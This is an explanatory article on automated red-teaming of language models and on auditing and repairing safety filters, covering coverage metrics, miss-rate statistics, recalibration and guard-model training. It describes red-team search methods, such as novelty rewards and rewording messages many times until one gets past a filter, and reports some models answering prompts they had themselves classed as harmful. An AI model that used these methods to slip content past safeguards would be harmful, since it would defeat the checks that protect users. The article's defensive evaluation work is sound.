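An automated red-teamer can make far more attempts than a person, but someone still has to decide what it tries next. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes HARM, which uses a taxonomy that divides eight risk categories into 71 broad themes, then into 274 groups and 2,255 specific terms. A program samples terms, favouring those with few questions so far, and has a language model write questions about them. This produced about 128,000 questions in six styles, including direct requests, role play and moral dilemmas.

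Eight categories and six styles make a grid of 48 cells, but none of them covers any of the 28 pairs of categories. The grid can show that a model handles misinformation better than crime, or role play worse than direct requests, but it leaves every overlap between categories untested. The newer guard model described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has the same gap. Its training examples cross each subcategory with the type of request, the depth of information and the format, but not with a second harm. Each of these three axes has three options, so a subcategory has up to 27 cells, and the developers can generate more examples for any cell that has too few.

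Another approach rewards novelty. Earlier systems trained a red-team model by rewarding it whenever the target gave a toxic reply. Once the model had found a few prompts that worked, it kept repeating them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward to

reward = toxicity of the reply − penalty for unnatural text + bonus for randomness + bonus for novelty

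A prompt earns the novelty bonus if its wording and meaning differ from those of earlier prompts. The new reward produced much more varied prompts, which drew at least as many toxic replies as before. The randomness bonus alone helped only slightly.

But novel wording doesn't guarantee a new combination, because a hundred insults about a hundred subjects would all look novel. A developer who wants to explore pairs could base the bonus on how often the model has tried each pair. If the nth attempt at a pair earns a bonus of 1/√n, the first earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This method would require a classifier to decide which pair each prompt belongs to, and the classifier's mistakes would misdirect the search.

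Recent coverage measures mostly ignore combinations of categories as well. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an attacker reaches. Six successful prompts, one per category, would get a full score without testing any of the 15 possible pairs.

*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) looks for "compound vulnerabilities" by checking whether risk scores in two domains are correlated across eight systems. But a system with weak safeguards can score badly in both domains without any special weakness where the domains overlap. With only eight systems, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

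*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring combinations. It uses a sample of harmful prompts to find the main directions in which a model's internal state varies, then scores a test set by how many of these directions, and how many combinations of them, the set activates. Adding near-duplicates or harmless prompts barely raises the score. But the directions are statistical patterns that may not match policy categories, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the test set covers a particular combination of categories, such as a threat that includes an address.

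### How much of the unsafe space a test set covers

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measure what existing safety benchmarks leave out. They test AI agents that use tools such as email, where the harm lies in what the agent does, so their numbers don't describe content filters. Their system, SafeAudit, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the agent's tools and lists sequences of actions in which something could go wrong. For example, a search for the "billing head" returns both an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends confidential figures to the contractor.
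2. The language model turns each pattern into concrete requests, varying the user's job, situation and instructions. With 25 patterns and 20 requests for each, this gives 500 test cases.
3. For every case in the existing benchmark, a language model writes a safety rule that would have prevented the failure. The researchers reduce these to a short list, with between 7 and 20 rules for each set of tools when GPT-4o mini was the agent.
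4. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one by one and rerun the new cases that are still unsafe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that remain unsafe after the last rule.

The table shows uncovered rates for four of the twelve sets of tools, all from one benchmark.

| Agent's model | Email | Health | Travel | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | 69.6% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
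| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.2% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 46.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 13.4% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Listing patterns first seems to help. For GPT-4o mini on email, the uncovered rate was 56.4% with SafeAudit and 31.8% when a model wrote unsafe patterns directly from a description of the agent.

Chen and colleagues summarise their results by saying that more than 20% of unsafe patterns were left uncovered, but on a second benchmark the rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku was between 6% and 11%. The large differences between models suggest that the rate partly measures how well an agent applies rules to new cases, not only how complete the benchmark is. The researchers also told the generator to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, so the uncovered rate is a share of cases chosen to be difficult.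 The share of all unsafe situations could be much lower.

The rate rose as the researchers used more test cases, then levelled off. This could mean that the tests have covered most of the space, or that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of test cases.

A developer could use the same method on a guard model that reads a written policy, but the meaning of a remaining miss would depend on the intersection. If a message contains a threat and an address, existing rules already prohibit both, so a miss would mean the model failed to apply them. If each part of a message is permitted alone, the policy may need a new rule.

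The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations so far. If 10 types have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 conversations, the chance is about 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on this chance. Developers can check the bound after every conversation and stop testing when it is low enough.

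To apply this to overlaps, the developer should count each combination as its own type. Otherwise, a threat that includes an address would not count as new if threats and addresses had already appeared separately. The conversations must also be a random sample of expected use, or differ from it in a known way. Red-team attempts seldom meet this condition, so users may still find new failures after a red team has stopped finding them.

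### Why a count of successes is not a miss rate

Red-teamers usually keep only the messages that get past the filter. If a team reports 40 missed messages that combine harassment with a privacy violation and 10 that are only harassment, the combination may be harder to catch, or the team may simply have tried it more often. Readers can't tell which unless the team also reports how many messages of each kind it tried.

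Even a published success rate can hide the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often count an attack goal as achieved if any one of many tries succeeds. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Suppose a filter misses 2% of messages, whether they contain one violation or two, and testers reword each combined message 50 times but each single-violation message only 5 times. If the misses are independent, the testers will get at least one version through for about 64% of the combined messages and 10% of the single-violation messages.

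The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also create a false difference. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured success rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the judge's recall and FPR its false-positive rate. Suppose attacks really succeed 10% of the time, with one violation or two, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes. If it wrongly counts 5% of failed single-violation attacks but 15% of failed combined ones, perhaps because they contain more alarming words, the measured rates will be 13.5% and 22.5%. The difference of 9 percentage points comes entirely from the judge.

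Automated searches are especially prone to this problem because they look for whatever the judge rewards. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model, which had produced none in its developer's tests. In one of their published examples, the model replies that a question about a Chinese cook doesn't make sense. The classifier gave this odd but hardly toxic reply an 88% probability of being toxic.

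Prompts written to violate a policy may not actually violate it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another team had written as violations of rules on political activities. They judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were permitted.

### From a find to a confirmed failure

A filter can miss a message with two violations for reasons unrelated to their combination. Suppose it misses a short story in which a character threatens a real person and reveals her address. The auditor should test one version with only the threat and another with only the address. If the filter misses both versions, the fictional setting is the more likely cause. If it blocks the threat-only version, adding the address may have hidden the threat.

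*StepSafe* (2026) describes a related control for AI agents, which pairs each of 512 unsafe red-teaming records with a matched harmless version. To test an overlap between policy categories, the auditor also needs versions that each contain only one of the violations.

One matched example can be a fluke, especially if its score is close to the threshold. To find out whether the problem is general, the auditor can pass it on to a confirmatory sample:

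1. The red team logs every attempt, including those that the filter blocked, along with the assigned pair of categories.
2. The auditor removes near-duplicates, groups the finds by suspected cause and writes down a prediction, such as "the filter misses more threats when they come with a home address".
3. Writers who haven't seen the finds create new matched sets, following the same rules on templates, sample sizes and raters as in an audit of pairs. Nobody drops a set because of how the filter handled it.
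4. The auditor fixes the filter's version and thresholds, runs all the sets and calculates the excess miss rate, leaving out the original finds.

The miss rate should exclude the red team's original finds because the team selected them for being missed. If the team tried 1,000 combined messages and the filter missed 50, rerunning those 50 would give a miss rate of 100%, provided the filter always returns the same verdict on the same message. New messages of the same kind might give 5%. If the filter also misses 5% of single-violation messages, the combination has not raised the miss rate. The developer should still look into the 50 failures, but their cause is probably something other than the combination.

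## Repairing weak combinations without blocking too much

Once an auditor confirms that a filter misses a combination, the developer needs to know why, because a repair that fixes one fault may not fix another. The filter's scores can help show the cause. Suppose the filter misses 40 messages that each contain a threat and a home address. If most of them score between 0.35 and 0.5 while harmless versions score below 0.1, lowering the threshold may be enough. If the threatening and harmless versions both score about 0.02, no threshold can separate them.

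| What the developer finds | Probable fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Missed messages score higher than harmless ones | Threshold or calibration | Recalibrate the scores |
| Missed messages score no higher than harmless ones | Too few training examples of the combination | Add examples, with near-identical harmless ones |
| The filter recognises each part but not what they mean together | It has not learned to judge the parts jointly | Train on whole combinations, harmful and harmless |
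| No rule covers the combination | Gap in the policy | Write a rule for a model that reads the policy |

Relabelling or pseudo-labels can fill in missing second labels. Where categories interfere with each other, it may help to use specialists like RouteGuard's or, in image generators, to steer away from one category at a time.

Some apparent misses need no repair. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 of its guard model's errors on public benchmarks and concludes that 77% of the supposed misses were harmless prompts with wrong labels. Only 3% of the false alarms had wrong labels. But the review used the developers' own policy and covered only errors, so a wrong label that the model agreed with still counts as a success. A developer who corrects labels should recheck some of the successes too.

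### Recalibrating without a list of groups

Multicalibration can correct scores that are too low for one group of messages, but most methods need someone to list the groups first. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a method from Meta that needs only a list of features. For a filter, these might be the category scores, the length of the message and its language. The method works like this:

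1. Convert the filter's scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. Train gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. The trees use the features and the current score to predict how much to add to the log-odds.
3. Multiply the corrected log-odds by a constant, usually close to 1, because boosting deliberately makes its corrections a little too small.
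4. Repeat with the new scores as input, since correcting one group can upset another. Stop when another round would make predictions worse on held-out data. If even the first round does so, keep the original scores.
5. Retrain on all the data with the chosen number of rounds.

The trees find the groups, so one branch might contain messages with harassment and privacy scores above 0.2 and an overall score near 0.3. Suppose a filter gives 10,000 messages a score of 0.3, and 1,000 of them fall in this branch. If 750 of the 1,000 are violations, their log-odds should rise from ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85 to ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, a correction of +1.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter then blocks all 1,000. It catches 750 violations that it used to miss, but also blocks 250 permitted messages.

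Rare combinations are harder to correct because, by default, each group must contain at least 160 messages, and the sum of p(1 − p) across the group must be at least 20, where p is a message's score. At a score of 0.3, each message contributes 0.21, so 160 messages are enough. At 0.02, each contributes only 0.0196, so the group needs about 1,020. These minimums protect against overfitting, but correcting the filter's most confident mistakes takes the most data.

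On eleven public datasets, mostly about income, employment and credit, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 1% for the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Meta then tested MCGrad on 27 models in live use against Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single curve. MCGrad did significantly better on 24, and Meta adopted it for those.

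On another Meta platform with 120 models, the median model's calibration error fell by 54%, but its precision-recall score improved by only 0.3%. About a tenth of the models lost 2% or more of their precision-recall score. Tax and colleagues looked into some of the worst results and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

The MCGrad paper doesn't say whether any of these models filter content, and it doesn't test the method on text. It also warns that MCGrad can make predictions worse when the data change after training. This is a concern for filters because people trying to get past them keep changing their wording.

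Recalibration can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones when the filter gives both the same score. Suppose a filter gives a score of 0.02 to 100 messages that combine a threat with an address and to 900 harmless ones, and no other feature distinguishes them. Recalibration would raise the score of all 1,000 to 0.10, the fraction that are harmful, but the developer still couldn't block the 100 without blocking the other 900.

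MCGrad can do somewhat better than Platt scaling here because it can use features the original model didn't use. In one of Meta's models, it raised the precision-recall score from 0.18 to 0.24. Platt scaling can't raise it because it never changes the order of the model's scores. But if the features don't distinguish the two kinds of message either, the filter itself has to get better at telling them apart.

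### Adding harmful examples and their harmless twins

The obvious way to improve the filter is to train it on several hundred messages that combine a threat with an address, but it could learn to block any message that mentions both. If every training example with both topics is a violation, the filter may well block a woman who writes, "My ex says he'll hurt me, and he's posted my address online. What can I do?"

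*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an accidental case of this problem. For an early version of the model, the researchers translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The researchers then translated harmless examples as well.

Their main technique is to write a harmless twin for every harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and much of the vocabulary but changing the purpose. The twin for arson might be about fire investigation and still use words like "accelerant" and "ignition point". Each twin takes one of nine perspectives, such as law, history, journalism or detection, and leaves out operational detail.

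Of the 1.26 million items in the final dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts. The ordinary prompts address a different kind of false alarm, in which a model flags messages that are nowhere near a violation.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.909 on seven benchmarks and had a false-positive rate of 4.3%. These are good results, but the researchers report no version trained without the twins, so it's unclear how much the twins contributed. The improvement that Markov and colleagues got from contrasting sentences about people and objects is more direct evidence for this kind of repair.

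Balancing the data did not remove all the over-blocking. In a multilingual test, the same model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, but only 16.2% in European languages. The researchers partly blame a shortage of harmful examples in the first two groups. But Chinese, Japanese and Korean had an even smaller share of harmful examples (25%, against 29% and 30%), and the model flagged only 22.5% of harmless prompts in those languages. The cause is unclear, and a developer shouldn't assume that balancing the data has removed a shortcut.

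One twin per harmful message is too few for an overlap between policy categories. The developer should write new matched sets like the auditor's and label every violation in each message. The training data should also include harmless messages that discuss both topics, such as the woman's request for help, a lawyer's letter or a news report.

### Training on whole combinations

When each part of a message is permitted, the filter has to learn what the parts mean together. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, trained a guard model called PerceptGuard for this. It checks requests to video generators that accept any mixture of text, images, audio and video. During training, the model scores each part separately and then the whole request, and it incurs a penalty if the scores break one of these requirements:

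| Training example | Requirement for the score of the whole |
|---|---|
| Harmless parts, harmful whole | At least 0.2 above the highest-scoring part |
| One harmful part among harmless ones | No more than 0.05 below the harmful part |
| Harmless parts, harmless whole | No more than 0.05 above the highest-scoring part |

The last requirement keeps the model from treating every combination as suspicious.

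These penalties compare scores with one another, so they don't ensure that a harmful request scores high enough to be blocked. In an example from the paper, two requests have parts that score no higher than 0.02. The first request is harmful as a whole and scores 0.22, while the second is harmless and scores 0.04. Both scores meet their requirements, since the first is 0.2 above 0.02 and the second is only 0.02 above it. The model correctly ranks the harmful request higher but still lets it through at a threshold of 0.5.

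A threshold of 0.1 would separate these two requests, but it might block many other harmless ones. PerceptGuard therefore also trains on the correct label for each whole request, using binary cross-entropy. The loss is −ln(0.22) = 1.51 for the harmful request and −ln(0.96) = 0.04 for the harmless one, so training mostly raises the harmful request's score.

Jiang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured recall on 11,024 attacks. With ordinary safety labels, the model caught 71.4%. Adding the penalties raised this to 76.2%, then training on written explanations raised it to 82.2%, and labels for the type of attack raised it to 86.1%. The penalties account for about a third of the improvement.

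PerceptGuard also flagged only 8.6% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni, another guard model, and 10.2% for the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni. But PerceptGuard's training data contain almost no safe examples of one common combination, text with an image (3 of 5,118). A model could learn from this that such pairs are usually harmful, so a developer should check their false-positive rate separately.

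The parts in this study are different media rather than policy categories, but the requirement for one harmful part could be adapted to overlaps. A message with a threat and an address would then have to score no more than 0.05 below the same message with only the threat. In the earlier softmax example, adding the address lowered the harassment score from 0.82 to 0.45, so the penalty would be 0.82 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.32. Drops like this can produce a positive excess miss rate, though Jiang and colleagues did not test the penalty on policy categories.

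### Writing a rule for the combination

Sometimes the filter works as intended but the policy has a gap. If no rule prohibits posting a person's name with a photo of their house, a developer can write one and give it to a guard model that reads the policy each time it checks a message.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes a model trained on the same content under different policies, with the correct answer changed to match each policy. For example, an unsafe item becomes safe when the researchers add an exemption that covers it. In its slow mode, the model decides whether each rule applies, one at a time, before giving a verdict.

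When the rules changed between items, the model's accuracy was 74%, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL 8B, a general-purpose model of similar size. The model still got about a quarter of its answers wrong, so a new rule needs the same testing as any other repair.

SingGuard also has a fast mode, which gives a verdict without reasoning, and a hybrid mode, which reasons only if the model isn't confident in its first answer. The hybrid mode saves time, but it may not help with a weak combination. If the model is confidently wrong about messages that combine a threat with an address, it will judge those messages without reasoning.

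### General-purpose models against specialised filters

A general-purpose model can also replace the filter or check its decisions. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised systems with general models that were asked whether prompts were harmful. GPT-4 ranked first, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 18.9% for the best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo. GPT-4 caught all the direct requests that violated privacy, while Llama Guard 4 caught 43%.

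The models in that study are old, and some of the comparisons were uneven. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught almost none of the direct harmful requests, apparently because they look for patterns typical of jailbreaks. NeMo was a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. The study is therefore better evidence that general language ability helps than that specialised training doesn't help.

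*SingGuard* has newer results, which mostly favour specialised models. The table shows average F1.

| Model | Type | Text requests | Text replies | Images alone | Images with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard 8B | Specialised | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.909 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Specialised | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.857 | 0.648 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 0.860 | 0.780 | 0.811 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | General | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.797 | 0.817 |
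| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 0.804 | 0.743 | 0.779 | 0.766 |

SingGuard's developers ran this comparison themselves and trained their model on the training portions of some of the same datasets. It could therefore learn how those datasets' annotators separated safe from unsafe content, while the general models had to infer this from the written policy. Companies have also released stronger general models since.

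Whether a general or a specialised model handles combinations better may depend mainly on whether the specialised model was trained on that kind of content. On sets of harmless images, general models beat ready-made filters but had no clear advantage over MiShield, which Lv and colleagues had trained for the task. PerceptGuard, another specialised model, beat Qwen3-Omni, a general model about ten times its size. A general model is therefore a sensible second check for combinations the filter wasn't trained on, and a specialised model is cheaper to run once there are enough examples to train it.

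A separate harm check on prompts can help even if the same model runs the check and answers the user. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had separately classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

### What each added detector costs

It is tempting to add a separate detector for every weak combination, but under the union rule each one brings its own false alarms. If 20 detectors each flag 0.5% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, the filter blocks

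1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of harmless messages. Adding a detector for each of the 105 pairs in a fifteen-category policy would make this much worse:

| Detectors, each with a 0.5% false-positive rate | Harmless messages blocked, if errors are independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 categories | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 15 categories and 10 pairs | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| 15 categories and all 105 pairs | 45.2% | 60% |

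The real figure would probably be lower than the middle column shows, since detectors that share a model tend to make the same mistakes. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 2% with 120 independent detectors, each could flag only about 1 harmless message in 6,000. To show with 95% confidence that one detector meets this standard, an auditor would have to run it on nearly 18,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

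Adding even one detector can block many harmless messages for each extra violation it catches. Suppose a platform gets 400 messages a month that combine harassment with a privacy violation, and a million harmless messages. A new detector reduces the miss rate for the combination from 18% to 5%, so the filter catches 52 more violations. If the detector flags 0.5% of harmless messages, it could also block up to 5,000 of them, or about 96 for every extra violation caught. At that rate, the detector is worthwhile only if missing one of these violations is at least 96 times as bad as blocking a harmless message.

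The developer can block fewer harmless messages by running the new detector only on messages with harassment and privacy scores of at least 0.1. Suppose 1% of harmless messages meet this condition and the detector flags 5% of those, a higher rate because they are harder to judge. It would block 500 harmless messages, or about 10 for every extra violation it catches, if all 52 violations also meet the condition. The detector would miss any violation that scores below 0.1 in either category.

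Retraining the existing detectors on the weak combination avoids adding a new detector with its own false alarms, but it can raise the existing detectors' false-positive rates. Models that take the policy as input have a similar problem. SingGuard labels content unsafe if any rule applies, so each new rule can add false alarms much as a new detector would.

### Retesting after the repair

After a repair, the developer should test the old and new filters on the same messages, at the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. The test needs at least three kinds of material:

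1. **Fresh messages from the repaired cell.** The rules of the original audit apply, and the writers also shouldn't have seen the added training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a useful precaution, which is to keep a prompt, its harmless twin, and all their rewordings and translations in the same part of the data, so that no near-copy of a test message appears in training.
2. **Messages from adjacent cells.** These include each violation alone and the other pairs that contain one of the two categories. With fifteen categories, there are 26 such pairs. A better average can hide a weak spot here. PerceptGuard caught 86% of attacks overall and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 72%, but on requests that combined an image with a video, PerceptGuard caught 74% and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 78%.
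3. **Harmless messages that share both topics.** Ordinary traffic contains too few of these to reveal a problem, so the developer has to write or collect them.

Here are invented results for a filter retrained on threats that include an address, with 240 messages in each row except the last, which has 2,000:

| Test messages | Error measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and exposed address | Missed | 18% | 7% |
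| Threat only | Missed | 10% | 10% |
| Exposed address only | Missed | 30% | 27% |
| Threat and hate speech | Missed | 6% | 13% |
| Harmless, about threats and addresses | Blocked | 6% | 21% |
| Ordinary harmless traffic | Blocked | 2% | 2% |

The excess miss rate for the repaired cell has fallen from 8 to −3 percentage points, and results on ordinary traffic have not changed. But the filter now blocks a fifth of the harmless messages about threats and addresses, many of which could come from victims. The filter has probably learned to react to the two topics together, so the developer should add more harmless examples before releasing it.

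The developer should also use new messages to check the higher miss rate for threats combined with hate speech, in case this pair stood out among the 26 adjacent pairs only by chance. Test messages used in the next round of training can't be reused in the next test, so every repair needs a new test set.
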